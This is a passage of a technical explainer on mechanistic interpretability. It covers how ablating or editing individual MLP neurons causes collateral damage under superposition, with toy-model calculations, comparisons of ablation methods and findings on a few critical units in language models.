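# Collateral damage from ablating or editing individual neurons under superposition

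## Neurons, features and the ways of removing a neuron

A neural network computes with many simple units called neurons. One way to learn what a neuron does is ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what goes wrong. People also edit neurons, for example to correct a factual error in a language model or remove an unwanted capability. Collateral damage is any change in the network's behaviour beyond the one intended.

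Removing a neuron should cause a good deal of collateral damage, because many neurons are active for several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in a language model is active on both Python code and passages from romance novels. Silencing it to make the model worse at Python also removes whatever it contributed to the romance passages. If networks store many more features than they have neurons, most neurons should be like this, and few edits to a single neuron should be free of side effects. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much damage occurs in real models.

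### What counts as a neuron

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. One part of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

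$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i h_i v_i .$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after normalisation, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry of $h$. The value of that entry, $h_i$, is the neuron's activation, and it depends on the dot product of $x$ with row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$. Neuron $i$ adds $h_i v_i$ to the stream, where the fixed vector $v_i$ is column $i$ of a second matrix, the down-projection. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and LLaMA-2-70B has 80 layers of 28,672.

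Many recent models use a gated version, in which the activation is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are different linear functions of $x$. The activation can be positive or negative because $u_i can be either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that such a neuron responds to one input direction when its activation is large and positive, and to a roughly perpendicular one when it is large and negative. They therefore count each neuron as two features, and setting a gated neuron to zero removes both.

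Some papers also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream or of the MLP block's output, but these are different objects. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If a vector passes only through linear maps, one can rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the next weights without changing what the network computes, so no set of axes is better than another. This doesn't work inside the MLP block, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes there form what is called a privileged basis. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves "neuron" for activations right after the nonlinearity. It also gives evidence that these axes are meaningful in trained models. On a task of recognising compound words, the best 50 individual neurons in a layer were better detectors than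 the best 50 directions of a random basis.

The choice of which activations to call neurons can matter more than other differences between studies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used activations before the down-projection than when they used coordinates of the MLP output. A finding that "neurons" are heavily entangled may therefore be about output coordinates, which nobody had reason to expect to be disentangled.

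### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "the text is French". The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, then any property that people can understand, and leaned towards a third option: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The usual working assumption is that the network represents each feature along a direction. The activation vector is then approximately a sum,

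$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on this input and $w_j$ is its feature direction. If $w_j$ lies along one axis, a single neuron carries the feature. Otherwise several do.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. The neuron for Python and romance novels comes from a thought experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They point out that such sharing might do the network little harm, because a text is rarely both Python code and a romance novel, and the rest of the network can use context to distinguish them.

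Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Some of the directions $w_j$ must then overlap, so the presence of one feature looks a little like the presence of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition more strictly: the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated error. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify.

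Polysemanticity is something one observes in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Each can occur without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, Python and romance, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, an example that Shi and colleagues use, gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both topics, but there is no superposition, because the layer has only two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other. (The example needs negative activations, which gated neurons allow but ReLU rules out.) Zeroing the first neuron turns both Python and romance into (0, 0.71), so nothing downstream can tell them apart, whereas removing the Python direction leaves romance untouched. Collateral damage from neuron ablation therefore doesn't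 prove superposition.

The reverse case occurs in word embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each word. Elhage and colleagues note that these can hold more features than dimensions. But embeddings have no neurons in the strict sense, and their coordinates have no special status, so it makes no sense to ask whether a coordinate is polysemantic. The question does make sense for neurons in an MLP layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that when a layer has more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature.

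According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotated feature directions or accidents of training in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, add another explanation. A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" seems to store two concepts, but it may only detect the word "bank". Across nine models, sentences that shared a word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning in different words. On GPT-2, however, their proposed correction removes the polysemantic label from only about 10% of the neurons that a standard score flags, averaged over layers.

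Whether a neuron appears polysemantic depends on how it is measured. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text, and finds an overlap above 60% in GPT-2 between the two classes of the IMDB dataset. Those classes are positive and negative film reviews, which are closely related, and a neuron that is highly active on all English prose would also meet the criterion. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B look about as coherent as learned features when judged only by their strongest activations, but clearly less coherent over the whole range. This matters for ablation, which removes weak activations as well as strong ones.

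### Ways of removing or changing a neuron

Suppose the Python-and-romance neuron has activation 4 on Python code, 3 on romance passages and 0 on everything else, and that each of those two topics makes up 5% of the text. Its average activation is then 0.35. The table gives the neuron's activation after each common intervention.

| Intervention | On Python | On romance | On other text |
|---|---|---|---|
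| None | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Resample ablation, value from a cookery text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample ablation, value from a romance passage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Amplification by a factor of 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value. It may not be a neutral state for the neuron, so setting the neuron to zero can itself do harm. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's value with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps the neuron near its usual level but, as the last column shows, adds a little of $v_i$ to every text on which the neuron was inactive. The average also depends on the reference set. For example, a neuron's mean over Python files is close to its value on Python, so mean ablation with that reference set would barely affect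 the capability.

Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, so the result depends on the input chosen. This can mislead when the neuron is polysemantic. For a neuron that responds to both Python code and romance, substituting the value from a romance passage lowers the activation on Python only from 4 to 3, and the experimenter may conclude that the neuron hardly matters for Python. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead substitutes the constant that harms the model's performance least. Amplification increases the neuron's activation to test its effect and, like ablation, affects both topics.

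These methods all act while the network is running, but one can also change the weights permanently. Setting $v_i$ to zero has the same effect as zero ablation on every future input, and pruning does this to many neurons at once. If an editor instead replaces $v_i$ with a new vector $v_i'$, perhaps to make the model state a different fact, the block's output changes by $h_i\,(v_i' - v_i)$ wherever the neuron is active. In the running example, the change is four times the difference on Python and three times the difference on romance, so the romance passages lose the neuron's old contribution and gain an unrelated one.

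Directional ablation removes a feature direction instead of a neuron. For a vector $d$ of length 1, it replaces $h$ by

$$h - (h \cdot d)\,d .$$

The product $h \cdot d$ measures how much of the activation lies along $d$, and the operation subtracts that amount. Every neuron with a nonzero entry in $d$ changes a little, but none necessarily goes to zero. If $d$ lies along the axis of a single neuron, the formula reduces to zero ablation of that neuron. This method also has side effects under superposition, since a feature whose direction overlaps with $d$ loses the overlapping part.

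Ablating a feature requires knowing its direction $d$. If the feature can be named in advance, the difference between the average activations with and without it may be a good enough estimate. For other features, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half computes $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, with a nonlinearity $g$ and offsets $b$, which gives each dictionary entry a strength, usually zero. Its second half adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths. Training rewards an accurate copy of $h$ that uses few entries. Each entry, or SAE feature, is only a candidate for a feature direction, and one ablates it by subtracting its current contribution from $h$. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues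 on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, in which SAEs accounted for about two thirds of the variance but came close to only 3 of the directions. A related tool, the transcoder, learns a sparse replacement for the whole MLP layer instead of a copy of its activations. In 13 publicly available transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that around half of the feature activity in late layers comes from entries that nearly coincide with a single neuron. For such entries, ablating the feature should have much the same effect as ablating the neuron.

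### Measuring the damage

Specificity, called locality in work on editing facts, is the degree to which an intervention's effect stays confined to its target. In the running example, the target effect is the loss of ability on Python, and the collateral damage is the loss on romance and everything else. Using these two losses to compare methods fairly takes more care than it may seem, and the experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa shows why.

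One study used 53 words with two senses each and, for every word, looked for neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish sense A from sense B. It then mean-ablated 142 neurons per group at the word's position and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, on sentences with each sense. Specificity was defined as the absolute difference between the change on the target sense and the change on the other. Ablating the sense-A neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 on sense A and lowered it by 0.10 on sense B, for a specificity of 0.66 (calculated before rounding). Specificity was 2.52 for the sense-B neurons and 0.24 for a group of "sense-blind" neurons, which are active for the word in either sense.

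Based on these scores, Ait Hou and Hwa call the sense-selective ablations 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind one. But the sense-blind ablation had almost no effect, changing perplexity by −0.07 on one sense and +0.17 on the other. An intervention with no effect on its target will rarely harm anything else. A score built on differences also grows with the strength of the intervention, because doubling both effects doubles the gap between them. Two interventions are comparable only when they affect the target equally, so one has to vary the strength of each (the number of neurons, the fraction of the activation removed, the scale of the direction) and measure the collateral damage at the point where both have reduced the model's Python ability by the same amount.

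The experiment also has a matched control, which ablates the same number of random neurons of the same kind. Removing any 142 neurons has some effect, so only the excess over the control is evidence about the chosen neurons. The random group scored 0.32, more than the sense-blind neurons and about half as much as the sense-A neurons. Ablating it also lowered perplexity, by 0.64 on sense A and 0.32 on sense B. Relative to this control, ablating the sense-A neurons raised perplexity by 1.19 on sense A and 0.22 on sense B, so the apparent absence of collateral damage was partly a result of using the intact model as the baseline.

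## What superposition predicts when one neuron is changed

How much damage ablating a neuron should do depends on how many features the network has, how many neurons each feature occupies, and how much the features' directions overlap. Nobody knows these details for a trained language model. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and so can calculate the damage exactly.

### A toy network with too few dimensions

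Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy network. Its input is a list $x$ of $N$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden vector $h = Wx$ with only $n$ entries, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

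Column $w_j$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ on hidden unit $i$. To recover feature $j$, the network takes the dot product $w_j \cdot h$, adds a bias $b_j$ and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the features the experimenter marks as important.

With five features and two hidden units, how many features the network represents depends on their sparsity. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

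The loss explains why. When exactly one feature is present, at strength 1, the loss summed over the possible features is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the read-out of another. Without the ReLU this cost would be $(w_j \cdot w_i)^2$, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing more features than dimensions would never be worth it. With the ReLU, negative overlaps are free as long as only one feature is present, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive ones. The sparser the features, the more often at most one is present. According to Shi and colleagues, the nonlinearity matters even for two features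 in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each unexplained.

The hidden units of this network have no nonlinearity of their own, so they aren't strictly neurons. But the calculation below assumes only that the activations are a sum of feature directions and that later layers read features with dot products. If both assumptions hold for an MLP layer's activations, the calculation applies to its neurons.

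### From one neuron to every read-out

Let every feature direction have length 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the read-out of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = w_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{k \neq j} (w_j \cdot w_k)\, x_k .$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the two parts as the desired value and the cross-talk from other active features. The same read-out is also a sum over neurons, $r_j = \sum_i W_{ij} h_i$. Zeroing neuron $i$ deletes one term of that sum, so the read-out changes by

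$$\Delta r_j = -W_{ij} h_i = -W_{ij} \sum_k W_{ik} x_k = -W_{ij}^2\, x_j \;-\; W_{ij} \sum_{k \neq j} W_{ik} x_k .$$

The term $W_{ij}^2 x_j$ is the loss of feature $j$'s own signal. The squared weights of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so $W_{ij}^2$ is the share of feature $j$ that neuron $i$ carries. The remaining term is the change in interference from other features. It can have either sign and can change the read-out of a feature that isn't present.

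Replacing neuron $i$'s activation with a constant $c$, as mean ablation does, changes the read-out of feature $j$ by $W_{ij}(c - h_i)$. Any change to the activation therefore alters the read-out of every feature with a nonzero weight on the neuron.

The three examples that follow apply the formula to invented layouts. Their numbers are original calculations, not published measurements.

### Example 1: two features at right angles

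Let Python lie along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and romance along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Like the pair in the previous section, these directions are rotated but not in superposition. The formula shows where the errors come from.

Zeroing the second neuron turns both features into (0.71, 0), so both read-outs are 0.5 whichever topic is present. Before the ablation, the romance read-out on a Python text was zero because the two neurons contributed +0.5 and −0.5. The ablation removes the −0.5, so the entire error in the romance read-out is altered interference.

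Zeroing the first neuron instead leaves (0, 0.71) for Python and (0, −0.71) for romance, which differ only in sign. A later ReLU could still separate them if only one topic appears at a time. If a text contains both at equal strength, the two values cancel to zero.

As with the earlier pair, ablating the Python direction leaves the romance feature unchanged. Zeroing a neuron causes damage only because the features are not aligned with the neurons. This damage is avoidable, because some choice of axes gives each feature its own axis.

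### Example 2: five features in two neurons

In the pentagon that the toy network learned, two neurons represent five features in directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Here, the first feature lies along the axis of neuron 1. The table gives the share of each feature that neuron 1 carries and the feature's read-out after neuron 1 is set to zero, when that feature is present alone at strength 1.

| Feature | Angle | Share carried by neuron 1 | Read-out after zeroing neuron 1 |
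|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 144° | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 216° | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.095 | 0.905 |

Erasing feature 1 weakens its two neighbours by about a tenth and the two features on the far side by about two thirds. The far features weaken more because their directions are closer to the line being removed, although they point the opposite way along it.

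Ablating feature 1's direction does the same damage as zeroing neuron 1, because the feature lies exactly along the neuron and the two operations are identical. Rotating the features relative to the neurons doesn't avoid the damage either. The squared cosines of five equally spaced angles always add up to 2.5, so zeroing any one neuron removes a total of 2.5 features' worth of signal. At most 1 of that can belong to the target, so the other four features must lose at least 1.5 between them. In Example 1 the total was 1, and aligning the axes with the features could limit the loss to the target. Under superposition, unlike misalignment alone, no choice of axes avoids the damage, and even an ablation along the correct feature direction causes some.

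### Example 3: 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons

The pentagon exaggerates the problem for large layers, because two dimensions leave the features little room to avoid each other. In Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, the toy network has 10,000 features, all equally important. When the hidden layer is wide enough, every feature gets a direction of nearly the same length, and the directions overlap about as much as random ones. The average squared overlap is close to

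$$\frac{N - n}{n\,(N - 1)} ,$$

which is the smallest value that geometry allows and approaches $1/n$ when there are many more features than dimensions. In a narrower layer, the network leaves some features out altogether, even though all are equally frequent. The width needed to fit them all grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at one time.

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 10,000 features, each on 50 randomly chosen neurons at weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{50}$, then each neuron helps represent about 500 features and carries 2% of each, so zeroing one neuron slightly weakens about 500 features.

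Ablating one neuron also barely weakens the target feature. Erasing a feature completely this way means zeroing all 50 neurons it occupies. Another random feature shares 2.5 of those neurons on average and loses 2% for each, or 5% in total. Directional ablation removes a fraction of the other feature equal to its squared overlap with the target, which averages 0.1%.

| | Zeroing the feature's 50 neurons | Directional ablation |
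|---|---|---|
| Dimensions removed | 50 | 1 |
| Average loss of another feature | 5% | 0.1% |
| Other features that lose 2% or more | about 93% | practically none |
| Combined loss of all other features | about 500 features' worth | about 10 features' worth |

Both averages follow from the fact that removing $d$ of $n$ dimensions reduces a random feature's strength by a fraction $d/n$ on average. The squares of a direction's coordinates add up to 1 over the $n$ dimensions. If the direction is random, all dimensions are equivalent, so each square averages $1/n$ and the squares for $d$ dimensions add up to $d/n$ on average. The average is the same whether the removed dimensions are neurons or feature directions. Neuron ablation does 50 times as much damage here only because it has to remove 50 dimensions to erase the target. If each feature occupied five neurons, the ratio would be 5, and if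 each occupied all 1,000, erasing one feature by zeroing neurons would erase every feature.

The ratio is the same for a partial ablation. Zeroing 25 of the 50 neurons halves the target and reduces another feature by 2.5% on average. Subtracting half of the target's component along its direction also halves the target, but reduces the other feature by 0.05%.

Superposition predicts that ablating a single neuron disturbs many features, but most of them only slightly. In a 3,072-neuron layer of the smallest GPT-2, the rule gives an average loss of 0.03% per feature when one neuron is zeroed. Large collateral damage requires removing either many neurons or one that carries a large share of some other feature. The rule gives only the average, so individual features can lose more. In Example 3, about one feature in ten shares at least five neurons with the target and loses 10% or more.

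### Why small losses may not show, until they do

A read-out can change without changing behaviour, because a threshold usually follows it. For example, a bias of −0.3 turns any read-out below 0.3 into zero. In Example 3, a single active feature typically causes a false signal of about ±0.03 in the read-out of an absent feature. Zeroing neurons may alter this signal, but the threshold removes it either way.

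This kind of threshold does not remove the loss in a feature that is present. If the feature's read-out falls from 1 to 0.95, a drop of 5%, the value after the bias falls from 0.70 to 0.65, a drop of about 7%. Whether that matters depends on the next step. If the network picks the highest-scoring token, a small loss can change the choice only if another token scored nearly as high.

This protection fails once enough losses add up. In Example 3, erasing ten random features by zeroing their neurons removes about 401 of the 1,000 neurons, because some of the features share neurons. A remaining feature then loses 40% of its read-out on average. After 24 erasures its average read-out is 0.29, which is below the threshold, so it disappears from the output. Ten directional ablations would reduce its read-out by about 1%, and 24 by about 2.4%. Testing a method by erasing one feature may therefore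 not reveal the severe damage it would do when erasing many.

Sparsity also makes damage hard to see in averages. A feature can lose strength only on inputs where it is present. If it is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and removing its neurons does harm $D$ there, the average harm over all tokens is $pD$. For example, if a feature is present on one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the model assigns the correct token less than half its previous probability there, but the average loss rises by only 0.001. Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names make up far less than one in a million tokens of ordinary text. A test set of 10,000 tokens would have at most about a 1% chance of containing a feature that rare, so an edit that destroyed all the model's information about such a person would usually go unnoticed.

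Altered interference is rarer still, because a noticeable error usually requires two features to be active at once. Two independent features that are each present on 5% of inputs coincide on 0.25%. This rarity is one reason superposition harms the intact network's performance so little. It also means that a standard test may not include the combinations of features that cause this kind of damage.

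Which features are damaged isn't random either. In small versions of the toy network, features that tend to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, while features that never occur together got opposite directions. If language models do the same, a topic such as Python would interfere most with topics that seldom appear alongside it. Testing a Python ablation on Java code would then miss much of the damage, and unrelated text such as romance novels would be a better test.

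### Features with a neuron of their own

The examples treat all features alike, but training doesn't. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it, as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

Capacity runs from 0, for a feature the network doesn't represent, to 1, for a feature at right angles to all others. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so more capacity for one feature can leave less for others. At the minimum of the loss, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount at full capacity, and gets nothing if it would reduce the loss by less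 even at zero capacity.

Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. How the network represents a feature depends on the feature's weight in the sum, $v_i$, and its kurtosis, $k$, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare large values and is high for sparse features. If $k$ is above 3, a feature gets its own dimension when $v_i > \lambda$, is not represented when $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$, and shares dimensions with other features in between. The cut-off $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available. If features are present on 5% of inputs, with uniformly distributed strengths when present, $k$ is 36, so they share dimensions when $v_i$ is between about $0.06\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If they are present on 60% of inputs or more, $k$ is at most 3 and they don't share dimensions.

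Capacity also gives the side effects of directional ablation. When all directions have length 1, removing feature $i$ costs the other features a combined

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{1}{C_i} - 1 .$$

This equals 0 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1 for a member of an antipodal pair (whose partner disappears completely), 1.5 in the pentagon, and about 10 in Example 3.

Architecture may affect whether an ablation badly damages a handful of features or slightly damages hundreds, even when the total damage is the same. Scherlis and colleagues show that a network that uses all its capacity divides its features into blocks that don't interfere with each other. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues tends to form many small blocks, such as pairs, while the network that computes squares puts all the features that share capacity into one large block. Each neuron has to mix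 many features in a large block, whereas small blocks make it possible to choose axes on which each neuron mixes only a few.

A feature can have a whole dimension to itself without having its own neuron. The features in Example 1 both have a capacity of 1, but ablating a neuron still harms them because they don't line up with the axes. A nonlinearity in the hidden layer makes features more likely to line up. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network, which had five neurons, on ten features. When the features were present on at least half of all inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were present on 20% to 50%, the three most important features had their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. At 5% to 8%, every neuron represented more than one feature.

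In a larger test, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were dedicated to one feature and others were heavily mixed. The dedicated neurons mostly served the most important features. Many mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. A feature's own loss depends on the squared weight, so such a neuron can be more specific than its weights suggest. If the weight is 0.9 for its main feature and 0.2 for a secondary one, zeroing the neuron removes 81% of the main feature and 4% of the secondary one.

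Under superposition, neurons in the same layer may therefore differ in how safe they are to remove. Removing some may have hardly any side effects, while removing others may damage many features, and a study of carefully chosen neurons may include only the first kind. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an ablation with little side effect in a transformer trained on number puzzles. Mean-ablating the neuron or neurons for one forced cell lowered the score of that cell's correct digit by 11.4, while the score for a second forced cell on the same board rose by 0.66.

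### An audit with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) also measured specificity against the true features in a toy network, for features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bal trained the network of Elhage and colleagues, with eight hidden units, on 32 features. At 95% sparsity and with steadily falling feature importance, the network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the hidden vectors and matched each true feature to the entry with the most similar direction.

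For each match, Bal presented inputs containing only the matched feature, set the matching entry to zero and passed the result through the network's output stage. Ablation specificity is the drop in the target's output divided by the average change in the outputs of all other features. A value near 1 means that the target changed about as much as the other features did on average. The better SAE, which allowed four active entries at a time, had a median specificity of 168.8. When Bal repeated the work with a fully deterministic training procedure, the median was 133.8, with a 95% interval from 107 to 167.

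These scores are favourable to the ablation because the test inputs contain only the target feature. Every other feature has zero strength, so its own loss ($W_{ij}^2 x_j$ in the derivation) is zero whatever the ablation does. The audit can only detect false signals, and the output ReLU removes many of those. Bal acknowledges that effects among features present at the same time remain untested. The audit also ablates SAE features rather than individual hidden units, so it confirms that ablation along learned directions can be precise but doesn't test the prediction that zeroing neurons is worse.

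Some SAE features with nearly perfect directions had no effect when ablated. In the better SAE, this happened for 2 of the 22 features, whose matches had cosine similarities above 0.999 (1 would be a perfect match). In each case, the matching SAE entry was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active entries, 17 of 22 matches had no effect, as did 3 of 18 in the repeated run. Most of the 17 were bad matches, since only about a tenth of the features in the poor SAE met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. Bal's abstract nevertheless describes the 17 as having met that standard.

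The near-perfect failures have a geometric cause. Features 1 and 8 of the network form an antipodal pair (cosine −0.9998). The SAE learned one entry for the line they share, and because its entries can only have positive strengths, that entry is active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Ablating it removes feature 1 with a specificity of 535 and leaves feature 8 intact. Setting the entry to a negative value raises feature 8's output, so the entry's direction is right for feature 8 even though the SAE never uses it for that feature.

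An SAE ablation can therefore be more specific than the directional ablation it approximates. Directional ablation along the line shared by features 1 and 8 would erase both features, because it removes both positive and negative components.

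## Other reasons why removing neurons does damage

Removing "Python neurons" from a language model may harm romance passages for reasons other than shared features. The value that replaces the activation may disrupt later layers, all processing may depend on the removed neurons, or removing any set of neurons of that size may do as much harm. Later layers can also compensate for the loss, which makes the damage from shared features look smaller than it is.

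### The replacement value can do harm

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, either by making the network treat the input as a different one or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so if one constant does more harm than another, the excess comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation therefore uses the least harmful constant.

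The paper measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to John, where the model has to predict the final "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so at least 89% of the apparent effect of zeroing came from spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the proportion could be very different for a single neuron.

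In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) worked with smaller units, the coordinates of the vectors that attention heads compute before the output matrix. The paper calls these units "neurons", but they aren't neurons in the sense used here. It proposed peak ablation, which sets a unit to its most common value, and compared it with other methods on randomly chosen units. The table combines both sets of results. Its second column gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each other method, and the last two give next-token accuracy after replacing half of all attention units.

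| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, GPT-2 small | Accuracy, OPT 1.3B | Accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | – | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | – | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 33.0% | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 11.1% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resample | 17.7% | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Peak, mean and zero ablation differ little in the last two columns, and in OPT the differences are about as large as the variation between random draws. Pochinkov and colleagues point out that most attention units have activations centred on zero, so the three replacement values are nearly the same. Resampling did far more damage than zeroing in their experiments, but less than zeroing in GPT-2 small. The source of the resampled values probably explains much of this difference. In GPT-2 small they came from other sentences of the same task, whereas Pochinkov and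 colleagues took them from random characters, random tokens or generated text.

Zeroing is most misleading when a neuron's normal values are far from zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, and later layers use the difference to judge truth. The neutral value is 5. Zero is well below the usual value for "false", so zeroing the neuron sends later layers a strong "false" signal on every statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale to make this visible. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and $\Delta$ is the opposite's activation minus the statement's own, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

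$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

A dose of +1 is the normal activation, 0 is neutral and −1 is the opposite statement's activation. In the example, zeroing gives a dose of −5 on true statements and +5 on false ones, so the model becomes much worse at recognising true statements and more confident that false ones are false. Replacing the activation with its mean over a balanced set of statements, which would be close to 5, would give a dose near 0. This isn't neutral for every pair of statements, because the midpoint varies between pairs and a small contrast $\Delta$ turns a small error into a large dose.

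The Python-and-romance neuron is inactive on 90% of text, so zero is its most common value and a good replacement. The best replacement therefore depends on the neuron. Optimal ablation adapts to the neuron, but the constant that does the least harm on Python may still do harm on romance. A study of collateral damage would have to choose the constant using a mixture of both.

### A few units that everything depends on

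Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal severely damages a model. They added noise to the input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units in that order until perplexity on a 30-token text rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units.

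The damage appeared suddenly. For two models with four critical units each, Qin and colleagues tried every subset and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 | about 387,000 |

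In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing three to seven units reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 44% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but after the units were zeroed it answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

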